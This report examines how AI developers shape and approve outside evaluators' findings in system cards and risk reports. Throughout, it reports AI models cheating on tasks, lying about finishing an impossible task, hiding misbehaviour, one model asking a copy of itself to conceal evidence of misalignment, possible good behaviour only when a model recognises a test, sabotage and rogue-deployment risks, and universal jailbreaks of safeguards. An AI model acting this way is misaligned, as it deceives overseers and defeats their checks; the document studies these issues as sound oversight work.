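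The remaining option is to test the model again after release. OpenAI has told the Future of Life Institute in every round that evaluators may publish independent tests of a deployed model without OpenAI's approval, and the third excerpt is consistent with that. Testing after release gives evaluators the most freedom and may work well for tests that need only ordinary access.

Retesting the public version is the most expensive option, because the evaluator has to repeat the work, possibly without the free credits and higher usage limits that OpenAI provides before a release. More importantly, the evaluator may be unable to repeat the same test. The public version has its safeguards switched on, so a biology evaluator would be measuring the model and its filters together. An evaluator looking for scheming would lose access to the raw chain of thought, which may be the only evidence that the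 model recognised a test. The second result could then differ from the first for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's summary. The evaluator could publish the new result, but would still need OpenAI's permission to publish the old one beside it.

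## What have evaluators said about developers' control over their findings?

METR has disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about risk, and that METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. METR has also said publicly that it approved the wording of one system card passage, which describes its work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Most of METR's statements are about developers' review of METR's own reports. They help a reader judge how freely METR can publish its account of a test, but not whether a developer's summary of the test is fair. METR and Apollo Research have also said a little about these summaries.

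### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 included a "Note on independence" with a footnote about the pre-publication review. Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a reply to a reader on LessWrong, an online forum. Sato wrote that the redactions had not changed the report's conclusions or tone, and considered the review reasonable because METR was writing for the public and did not intend the report as formal oversight.

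The redactions may still have mattered to readers. METR's staff could use the longer extracts of the model's reasoning to reach their conclusions, but readers who wanted to check METR's interpretation had only the shorter ones.

METR's next report on an OpenAI model, in November 2025, covered the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR disclosed at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version on November 14 and published the report five days later. The June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed the same approval, which METR explained in an almost identical footnote.

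In the June footnote, METR describes an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was a check for confidential information and intellectual property, and that OpenAI was not approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still supported the arrangement as a way to try out external evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

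The legal right matters because METR used non-public information to reach some of its most important conclusions. In the Codex-Max report, METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's models might complete six months later. Its aggressive projection was about 13 hours, and METR settled on an upper limit of 20 hours. METR wrote that confidential information from OpenAI, which the report does not disclose, had made it more confident in this limit.

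For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used incidents that OpenAI had shared with it to judge whether the company would notice a dangerously misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend. METR found the incidents fairly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported them. If METR had instead concluded from them that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion as long as the incidents were secret. METR could then have published only what public information supported.

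Some evidence suggests that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding. In the Codex-Max report, METR disclosed that it had learned only two days before sending OpenAI its draft that the version it was testing might have a bug. In the GPT-5.6 post, METR reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. A company using the review to protect its image would probably have tried to remove these passages.

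But OpenAI could easily accept METR's overall conclusions about both models. METR judged that Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models and that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, so OpenAI's restraint in these cases is only weak evidence of what it would do if METR's conclusion gave it a reason to delay a release.

METR's assurance that it made no "problematic" changes also does not rule out changes that it considered harmless. Sato listed the redactions for GPT-5, but METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol has no such list. The post does say that METR can freely publish the parts of the evaluation that relied only on "information that is now public". This is probably not a sign that OpenAI had started to withhold more, because METR used nearly the same sentence about Codex-Max seven months earlier.

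### A report that no company could veto

Between these two reports, METR negotiated better terms for a larger project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

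Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had a right to approve the public text, and METR called this lack of approval rights a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

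The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date. METR told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. OpenAI was therefore in roughly the same position as an evaluator that sees a system card before publication.

METR also explained in a footnote why the project did not provide robust accountability. The most serious limitation is that a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, possibly after reading METR's private report. A company that disliked the report could therefore have left without the public ever knowing it had taken part. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew.

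Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgement was subjective. It said that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not marked these removals in the report. METR's summary statement at the top of the report, that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, can therefore be true even if quite a lot of detail is missing.

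METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it said that this influenced the project's design, including the option to leave silently. It also influenced smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

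Some of this is ordinary editing, since a careful writer would drop a claim that was both shaky and irrelevant, regardless of whom it embarrassed. Avoiding comparisons hurts readers more, because a customer or legislator might reasonably want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best, and few outsiders have had inside access to all four. METR stood by its conclusions despite these compromises.

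A reader commenting on the report argued that METR needs its relationship with AI companies more than they need the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary project. METR takes no payment from the companies, so they can't pressure it by withholding fees, but they can refuse it access next time.

The better terms did not apply to METR's next report on an OpenAI model. OpenAI took part in the May project without a right to approve the result, but in June METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible reason is that METR might never publish a joint report if four competing companies could each veto it, a problem that doesn't arise with a report on a single company's unreleased model.

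### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic had even more formal power over a recent METR review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes to the wording and method in response to Anthropic's feedback, but kept all their conclusions.

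The review came out on October 20, 2026, but METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced a new approach on October 15. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future work to have different terms.

METR's first results from this deeper access appeared on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day,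 in which METR partly disagreed with the company.

METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so that readers would know roughly what was missing.

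The amount of redaction is a poor measure of a developer's control. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it, while in November it removed most of the best evidence. This is probably because the October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, whereas the November team had seen extensive private data. When an evaluator has deeper access, the developer will have more to redact, but the evaluator's conclusions may still be better informed than those of an evaluator that saw nothing secret.

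The November terms have one clear advantage over an unexplained cut. METR could tell readers that its conclusions depended on evidence they couldn't see, and readers can then decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that trust of this kind is a bad basis for safety standards. An auditor can certify a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on what the accounts should contain and how to check them. But in AI safety, Cotra argued, companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends heavily on its judgement, which other people need the evidence to assess.

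METR wrote of the November assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but only people with access to the private material could assess it.

### What evaluators have said about the summaries

All of this concerns texts that METR published itself. The clearest statement about a passage in a system card comes from METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text in the card (METR, 2026). METR then published the summary on its own website with a note explaining these steps.

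The three OpenAI cards lack this kind of record. Readers of METR's page know who wrote the draft, who could edit it and whether METR accepted the result. The note doesn't show what Anthropic changed, or whether Anthropic could have published the text if METR had refused to sign off.

METR's sign-off also covers less than a reader might assume. METR had ten business days of access and described its evaluation as preliminary. It gathered evidence about the model's effect on AI research but said this work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold in its policies.

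In the executive summary of the same card, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". The sentence doesn't name METR, although METR's test was presumably part of that testing. The sentence may well be accurate, since findings can be consistent with a claim that the evaluator didn't set out to verify, but a hurried reader could think METR had checked Anthropic's determination. METR signed off on the summary it had drafted, and nothing in its note suggests that it also approved the executive summary.

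Sato also commented on the GPT-5 card, apparently after a reader asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested. Sato said it was gpt-5-thinking, agreed that METR should have specified this, and pointed out that the system card's summary of METR's report was clearer on this point than the report itself.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives a longer account of Apollo's tests for deception and corrects some of the results in the same card. Apollo describes these as figures that "we reported in the system card", so it clearly regards the findings there as its own. That doesn't show that Apollo wrote the passage, since it could say the same if OpenAI had rewritten its account of the results.

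In one fairly simple correction, Apollo adopted a stricter definition of covert action in one test environment, a coding task that was impossible to complete. The rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%, which slightly lowered the overall rates. The revised averages across 24 environments were 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

Apollo also withdrew the suggestion that GPT-5 behaved well because it knew it was being tested. According to the card, the model was less likely to act deceptively in runs where it showed signs of knowing this. When Apollo repeated the analysis with improved methods, it still found a weak negative correlation across 3,110 runs from all environments combined (r = −0.051).

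However, differences between the environments explained this correlation. If one test looks obviously artificial and offers little temptation to deceive, while another looks realistic and offers a lot, pooling them would make awareness seem to go with honesty, even if awareness made no difference within either test. Apollo found no consistent relationship within individual environments, and in one of them the model was more likely to act covertly when it recognised the test. Apollo therefore no longer considered the correlation clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, though it couldn't rule this out.

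The problem was in Apollo's analysis, not in OpenAI's paraphrase of it. An evaluator can approve a summary and later learn that its own finding was weaker than it thought. Apollo could correct the record because it published a separate account, but it did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed that account or whether Apollo had approved the passage in the card.

Apollo's post is some evidence that Apollo was content with OpenAI's wording. Apollo was already discussing the card and correcting parts of it, so it had a good opportunity to object to how OpenAI had presented its work, but it did not. The evidence would be stronger if Apollo had said that it was free to complain.

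### Interpreting silence

An evaluator that says nothing about its section in a system card may be happy or unhappy with it. A happy evaluator may see no need to comment, since most people don't publish a statement every time someone describes their work accurately.

An evaluator's silence about a summary is informative only when a dissatisfied evaluator would probably have spoken. As an illustration with made-up percentages, suppose a reader initially thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied. If 95% of satisfied evaluators and 80% of dissatisfied ones would stay silent, silence raises the probability that this evaluator is satisfied from 50% to about 54%. If evaluators could speak freely and only 20% of the dissatisfied ones stayed silent, silence would raise it to about 83%.

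Many evaluators probably would not object publicly. Under terms like those OpenAI has published, an evaluator that objected could disclose confidential results, and it may not even be free to describe its contract. Restrictions like these date from the start of external testing, when a non-disclosure agreement covered METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude.

An evaluator also has to consider whether companies will let it run future tests. When METR explained in its early years that it had not audited those models, it listed several uncertainties about its future role in external evaluations, including whether AI companies would want to work with it and give it the necessary access. An evaluator in that position might reasonably decide that a slightly misleading sentence in a system card isn't worth a public argument. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that such considerations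 affect what an evaluator publishes, even when it takes no money from the companies and they have no right to approve its text.

Individual employees may not comment because they don't know enough. METR restricts its most sensitive work to the few people involved, so a METR researcher who has never complained about a developer's summary may not have known about the test. Government institutes may keep quiet for other reasons, including diplomacy and national security.

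An evaluator's silence about a developer's summary also isn't evidence of agreement if the evaluator hadn't seen the summary. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol contains no objection to OpenAI's summary, but METR published the post before OpenAI published its card, so METR could have objected only if it had seen a draft.

METR has committed to disclosing, in its reports on companies, any conflicts of interest that it could not mitigate. If METR published such a report without mentioning a conflict, a reader could fairly infer that METR didn't think it had a serious one. Readers can't infer this about an evaluator without a similar policy.

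Careless readers may think METR is less independent than other evaluators because its reports openly mention lawyers, vetoes and redactions. An evaluator whose reports mention none of these could be working under the same terms, or worse ones, and be unable to say so.

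## What is lost and what survives when a developer summarises a finding?

When an evaluator can't say whether it approved a summary, readers can still compare the summary with another account of the same test. The few comparisons available suggest that OpenAI's cards include most of the bad news but more often omit details readers need to judge how far to trust a finding, such as the size of its uncertainty. In one case, the card's summary of SecureBio's view of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards is also more favourable to OpenAI than SecureBio's own report.

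### METR's three time horizons

METR estimates a model's time horizon from over 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It fits a curve to the model's results, in which the chance of success falls as the human working time rises. The horizon is the working time at which that chance is 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes, so a model with an 11-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a job that takes a person 11 hours.

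A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so its result depends heavily on the longest ones. Suppose a model succeeds at nearly every task up to four hours long and cheats on most of the longer ones. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate drops on tasks just over four hours long, but if cheating counts as success, the rate barely drops and METR has to extrapolate to task lengths it never tested.

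Each of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure gives 11.3 hours, which may be too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours, but this assumes that a model that finds a loophole could also have done the work, and METR considers the figure far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that estimate's confidence interval is more than five years of full-time work.

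Any one of these figures would mislead on its own. Transformer points out that the lowest would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest, about 24 times as large, would suggest a startling jump in ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on the same day as METR's post. In the updated July card, OpenAI gives none of the three figures but explains that the result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating. Omitting figures that METR didn't endorse is defensible, and it stops anyone from quoting whichever one suits them. But readers of the card can't tell whether the choice of scoring rule changed the estimate by 20% or by a factor of 24.

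OpenAI had argued for this kind of detail six weeks earlier in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The playbook discusses METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR excluded successes that came from exploiting shortcuts. OpenAI wrote that an estimate is much more useful when readers can see "how much the result depends on that judgment". This advice was about evaluators' reports, and METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol follows it. OpenAI links to that report, so readers can find the figures there.

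OpenAI's summary also changes METR's reasons, though less obviously. METR based its conclusion about automated research on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI writes that METR considered "other evaluation results and incident-reporting shared by OpenAI" before reaching this judgement, which leaves out the trend and adds the incidents. METR did consider the incidents, but to judge whether OpenAI would notice a dangerously misaligned model. OpenAI's sentence is literally true, but it misleads readers about why METR was confident about automated research.

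OpenAI also left out METR's warning about future models. The incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The warning would be most useful to readers of a later card, where a lower rate of cheating would look like progress. METR added that ordinary testing before release can't determine whether models have learned this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

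However, OpenAI's paragraph about METR also leaves out favourable findings. METR commended the company for monitoring internal use closely and for not training the model against its chain of thought. METR also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of "Critical" for AI self-improvement, the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework. A company trying to flatter itself would probably have included these findings, so a wish to be brief explains the omissions better than bias does.

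### The jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards

UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. It found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that works across many forbidden requests. In the April card, OpenAI reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request it had given the institute and took experts six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

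OpenAI therefore disclosed both the failure and the missing check. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes the finding in slightly different words, probably the institute's own, but both wordings include the six hours and the unverified final version. Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards were good enough. The published caveat was clear enough for a journalist to base a critical article on it.

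The card is vaguer about why the check failed. OpenAI describes a configuration issue "in the version provided" without saying who provided it. Presumably OpenAI did, so the problem was on the developer's side. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the institute couldn't test a corrected version before the launch.

OpenAI described the same test again in May, in its playbook for evaluators. It mentioned the jailbreak and how widely it worked, but not that the final safeguards had gone unverified. The omission could be innocent, since OpenAI was arguing that evaluators should test safeguards with the strongest realistic attacks, and the final configuration didn't matter to that argument. OpenAI also left out its own repairs, though mentioning them would have made it look better. Still, someone who read only the playbook would not learn that an important question about a product already on sale was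 open.

OpenAI wrote both of these accounts. Comparing them shows that a caveat can appear in the first summary and be missing from the second, but it doesn't show whether the card left out anything the institute considered important.

### Unfavourable findings that survived

The least flattering number in Apollo's section of the GPT-5.5 card comes from an impossible programming task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. On Apollo's other tests of covert action, the model did nothing deceptive. OpenAI could instead have written that rates of covert action were low and similar to those of earlier models, and few readers would have suspected an exception.

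OpenAI also kept a caveat that weakens one of its best results, the evidence that GPT-5.5 doesn't hide its abilities. When Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50% on a test, the model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of those samples it showed signs of recognising a test of its alignment, compared with none when it had no reason to do badly. It may have behaved well because it knew what Apollo was looking for. Although OpenAI omitted the institute's unverified check from its May playbook, it repeated the 52% figure there, so the playbook doesn't show a consistent habit of dropping bad news.

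Apollo Research's own summary of its GPT-5.5 findings is more reassuring than the system card. Its *Scheming research* lists the models Apollo has tested for system cards, with a line or two of findings for each. The GPT-5.5 entry gives only Apollo's reassuring overall conclusion about scheming, without the 29% or the 52%. Entries this short have little room for exceptions, whoever writes them. Apollo doesn't always choose the reassuring result, since its entry for o1 records that the model used scheming as a strategy.

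Apollo's entries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 match OpenAI's sentences word for word, except that Apollo writes "we". Apollo was willing to publish those two carefully qualified conclusions as its own, whoever drafted them.

In the July card, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. The institute often needed only hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model as capable as before. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the ones that the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI included this forecast despite an obvious motive to cut it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) later reported no such jailbreaks below an estimated cost of $14,000.

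### SecureBio's reports and OpenAI's summaries

SecureBio published its own account of its GPT-5.5 tests, and the section on them in OpenAI's system card follows SecureBio's summary almost sentence by sentence. The section keeps SecureBio's most serious conclusion, that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", and its admission that it had not systematically tested whether people could get round the safeguards.

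In its system card, OpenAI described the tested versions more favourably than SecureBio did. OpenAI reported that they had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model, whereas SecureBio called their behaviour "consistent with" that of earlier models such as GPT-5.4.

After praising GPT-5.5's refusals, SecureBio also warned that people could weaken them by rewording a request, but that sentence isn't in the card. Later in its report, SecureBio says that some refusals still contained part of the answer. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but SecureBio drew no firm conclusion because some safeguards had been active only for GPT-5.4.

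The more favourable verdict in OpenAI's card may have come from SecureBio. OpenAI's summary describes a "conceptual-practical" boundary in what the model will discuss, a phrase that appears deep in SecureBio's report but not in SecureBio's own summary, so OpenAI was probably using text that SecureBio had supplied. SecureBio may have written "stronger" in an earlier draft and changed its mind before publishing.

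OpenAI and SecureBio largely agree about what GPT-5.6 can do. Both give it a score of about 68% on a test of rare expert knowledge, roughly nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. OpenAI's wording is slightly more alarming in one place, where it reports SecureBio's conclusion that the model could provide "substantial uplift" (help) to some people. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift".

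The main gap is that OpenAI's section on SecureBio doesn't mention a test of the model's safeguards. After the limited release in June, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that its own monitoring system caught 94.8% of the cases in a biology test set. The two tests used different prompts and measured different things, so the results may not conflict, but a reader who saw both would want the difference explained.

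SecureBio doesn't give a date for its safeguard test. The test may have finished too late for the July 9 card, in which case nobody decided to leave the result out. OpenAI could still have added the result afterwards, as it did in August with its own material on automated attacks.

### Why these comparisons can't show how common distortion is

All of these cards come from OpenAI, and most of the comparisons were possible only because an evaluator had also published something. The summaries in this sample are probably better than average, because a developer has more reason to be careful when it knows readers will see the original than when its summary will be the only public account.

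The public texts also aren't the private reports that the evaluators sent. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, so readers couldn't detect a finding that was left out of both the post and the card. Even a clear difference between the public texts may not come from the developer's editing. Apollo's stricter definition of deception, for example, sharply lowered one of its GPT-5 rates after the card came out. A reader who compared the two figures without knowing this might have concluded that OpenAI had overstated the rate.

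The comparisons are therefore more useful for showing how a summary could mislead without containing a false sentence. They can't show how often summaries distort findings or what anyone's motives were.

### How true sentences can mislead

Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI included the caveat that the model might be equally aware of the tests but mention them less. Without that caveat, this ambiguous result would have looked like an improvement, because a model that doesn't know it is being tested can't behave well just to pass.

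A summary can mislead readers if it leaves out what the testers had access to. UK AISI placed models in situations where sabotage of safety research was already under way and measured how often they continued it. The rate was about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI advised caution in comparing these rates and disclosed that the institute could read the full reasoning of only the newest model. Leaving out details of access can also make a developer look worse. In the jailbreak tests, the institute could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of its safety monitor, which a real attacker couldn't.

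In April, OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's rate of test awareness as 22.1%, but in July it gave the rate as 43% when comparing the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures could both be correct, since Apollo may have changed its tests or used a different version of the model. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 16% is a much steeper fall from 43% than from 22.1%, and OpenAI did not explain why the two GPT-5.5 figures differ.

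A developer can also choose the more worrying number. On SecureBio's test of reproducing biological AI tools, OpenAI reported 85% for the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6, while SecureBio's public summary gives 82% for the version intended for launch. The higher score is arguably the right one for judging danger, since refusals can hide what a model can do.

A summary can answer a narrower question than the one readers care about. A developer may truthfully say that it has fixed every jailbreak an evaluator reported, but users and governments would rather know whether the safeguards will stop the next one. UK AISI answers that question in its forecast for GPT-5.6. Apollo's overall conclusions are narrow in a different way, because they compare each new model with earlier ones. A model could pose no more risk than its predecessors and still be dangerous if they were dangerous too.

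In the GPT-5.5 card, the paragraph about UK AISI's unverified check comes just before one about other outside testers. OpenAI ends the second paragraph by stating that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns". That phrase excludes UK AISI's jailbreak, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the final safeguards had also passed UK AISI's test.

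The GPT-5.6 card uses the opposite order, with OpenAI first reporting that it dealt with everything four private testing organisations had found, and then describing the institute's repeated success. At the front of the card, in a list of the six most important things to know, OpenAI says it tested its safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release and fixes jailbreaks as people report them. The institute's results come more than 70 pages later, so a reader who stops after the introduction learns about the intensive testing but not that a government institute broke the safeguards in every round.

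## What happens when an evaluator publishes its own agreement and disagreement?

When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, readers can see which of the company's claims METR accepts, which it doubts and why. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of its first three reviews, but became more critical of the evidence each time and called it inadequate in May 2026.

These reviews are the closest existing example of a statement of agreement and dissent, though METR was assessing Anthropic's argument about its own models rather than Anthropic's summary of METR's tests.

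### How a review works

Anthropic sends METR an unredacted draft and supporting material, such as a critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team. A small group at METR reads these and questions Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR then writes a review under its own name and shows Anthropic a draft of the review. The two organisations have a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic also checks the final text before METR publishes it.

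METR splits Anthropic's case into separate claims and marks each one on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. With separate marks, METR can report that a claim is probably true but badly argued. It calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, and "critical" if it would probably change that conclusion. METR recorded no critical issues in the first three reviews.

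METR tries to point out any opinion that depends on private evidence. For example, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably safe, partly because it resembled Claude Opus 4.5, which had behaved acceptably. METR wrote that it doubted this argument because of private information about how the two models' training differed. Readers can't check that information, but they know the objection depends on it.

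METR comments on Anthropic's redactions too, including whether the stated reasons are fair and whether any missing passage matters to METR's disagreements. Anthropic removed five passages from the Opus 4.6 report. METR found the removals justified overall, but thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic had labeled another removal as being for "public safety reasons", and METR wanted the label to mention operational security.

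### The pilot review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. "Sabotage" here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible, and METR agreed.

METR's main disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted this, but thought concealing a bad motive might not be a complex task. Training could make concealment something like an instinct, so that the model never wrote the motive down where anyone could read it. METR considered this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities.

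The most valuable result of the pilot came from METR's request that Anthropic confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought. A model penalised for writing down its bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of its report and later disclosed information about the problem in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

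METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against those of employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one such employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. The review therefore depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty, and the chain-of-thought episode shows that a company can give a wrong answer even when it is honest.

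Anthropic's report and METR's review are both dated October 28, 2025. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's objections, but METR did not list the ones it had dropped, so readers could tell that the criticism had an effect but mostly couldn't tell what had changed.

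### Agreeing with the conclusion and doubting the argument

In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the company again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It relied on four general claims, most of them about whether the model might have dangerous goals that its developer did not intend. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the version revised in March, gives these marks:

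| Anthropic's claim | Strength of the reasoning | METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals that the model pursues consistently | Sufficient | Agree |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
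| The model's limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult while the safeguards are in place | Significant issues | Agree |
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |

The third row contains METR's most important objection. In its alignment assessment, Anthropic searched for harmful goals by testing the model in simulated situations, studying its internal workings and monitoring its use. METR agreed that the search had found none, but that result is reassuring only if the search would probably have found any harmful goals the model had.

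METR had two reasons to doubt that. The model might behave well because it recognised that a scenario was artificial, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how often this happened or how much it mattered. METR also knew of some fairly mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it thought the assessment might have missed worse. METR's examples of misbehaviour include cheating in its time-horizon tests. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in exactly the same way.

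This doubt weakened other parts of Anthropic's case. The company had considered eight routes from sabotage to catastrophe, and METR thought Anthropic's arguments about three of them relied too much on the assessment. In those three, the model does safety research badly on purpose, poisons the training data of later models, or manipulates decisions inside a major government. METR marked all three "mostly agree".

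METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not expect to reliably catch worrying new abilities.

METR still accepted the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. If Anthropic had reported in a system card only that METR agreed the risk was very low, that would have been true, but readers would not have learned that METR had doubts about the alignment assessment or that it relied partly on evidence from after the release.

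### Why METR reviewed two versions

Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report on February 10, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and METR began its review the next day. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25. Anthropic revised the report in response and sent METR the new version on March 3. METR then published a review of each version and recommended the February review to readers because it assesses the report as METR first received it.

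The February review contains 8 significant and 15 minor issues, and the March review contains 6 significant and 9 minor ones. METR listed every issue it had removed, which it had not done in the pilot.

Anthropic could deal with the criticisms on the list in a week, and a careful writer could fix most of them by explaining more or claiming less. METR had complained that Anthropic didn't say clearly enough which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. It had also found two claims that Anthropic made without spelling out its reasoning, including the claim that poisoned training data could not easily compete with ordinary data. METR dropped all of these objections after the revision.

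METR's objections to the alignment assessment are the same in both reviews, and so is its overall conclusion. Anthropic could have answered the objections only with new research into how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test and whether it then behaved differently. The revision improved Anthropic's explanation more than its evidence, and a reader can see this only by comparing the two reviews.

If METR had published only the March review, its criticisms would not have matched the report that was then public, and Anthropic would have looked as though it had made a stronger case from the start. Publishing only the February review would have given Anthropic no credit for its changes.

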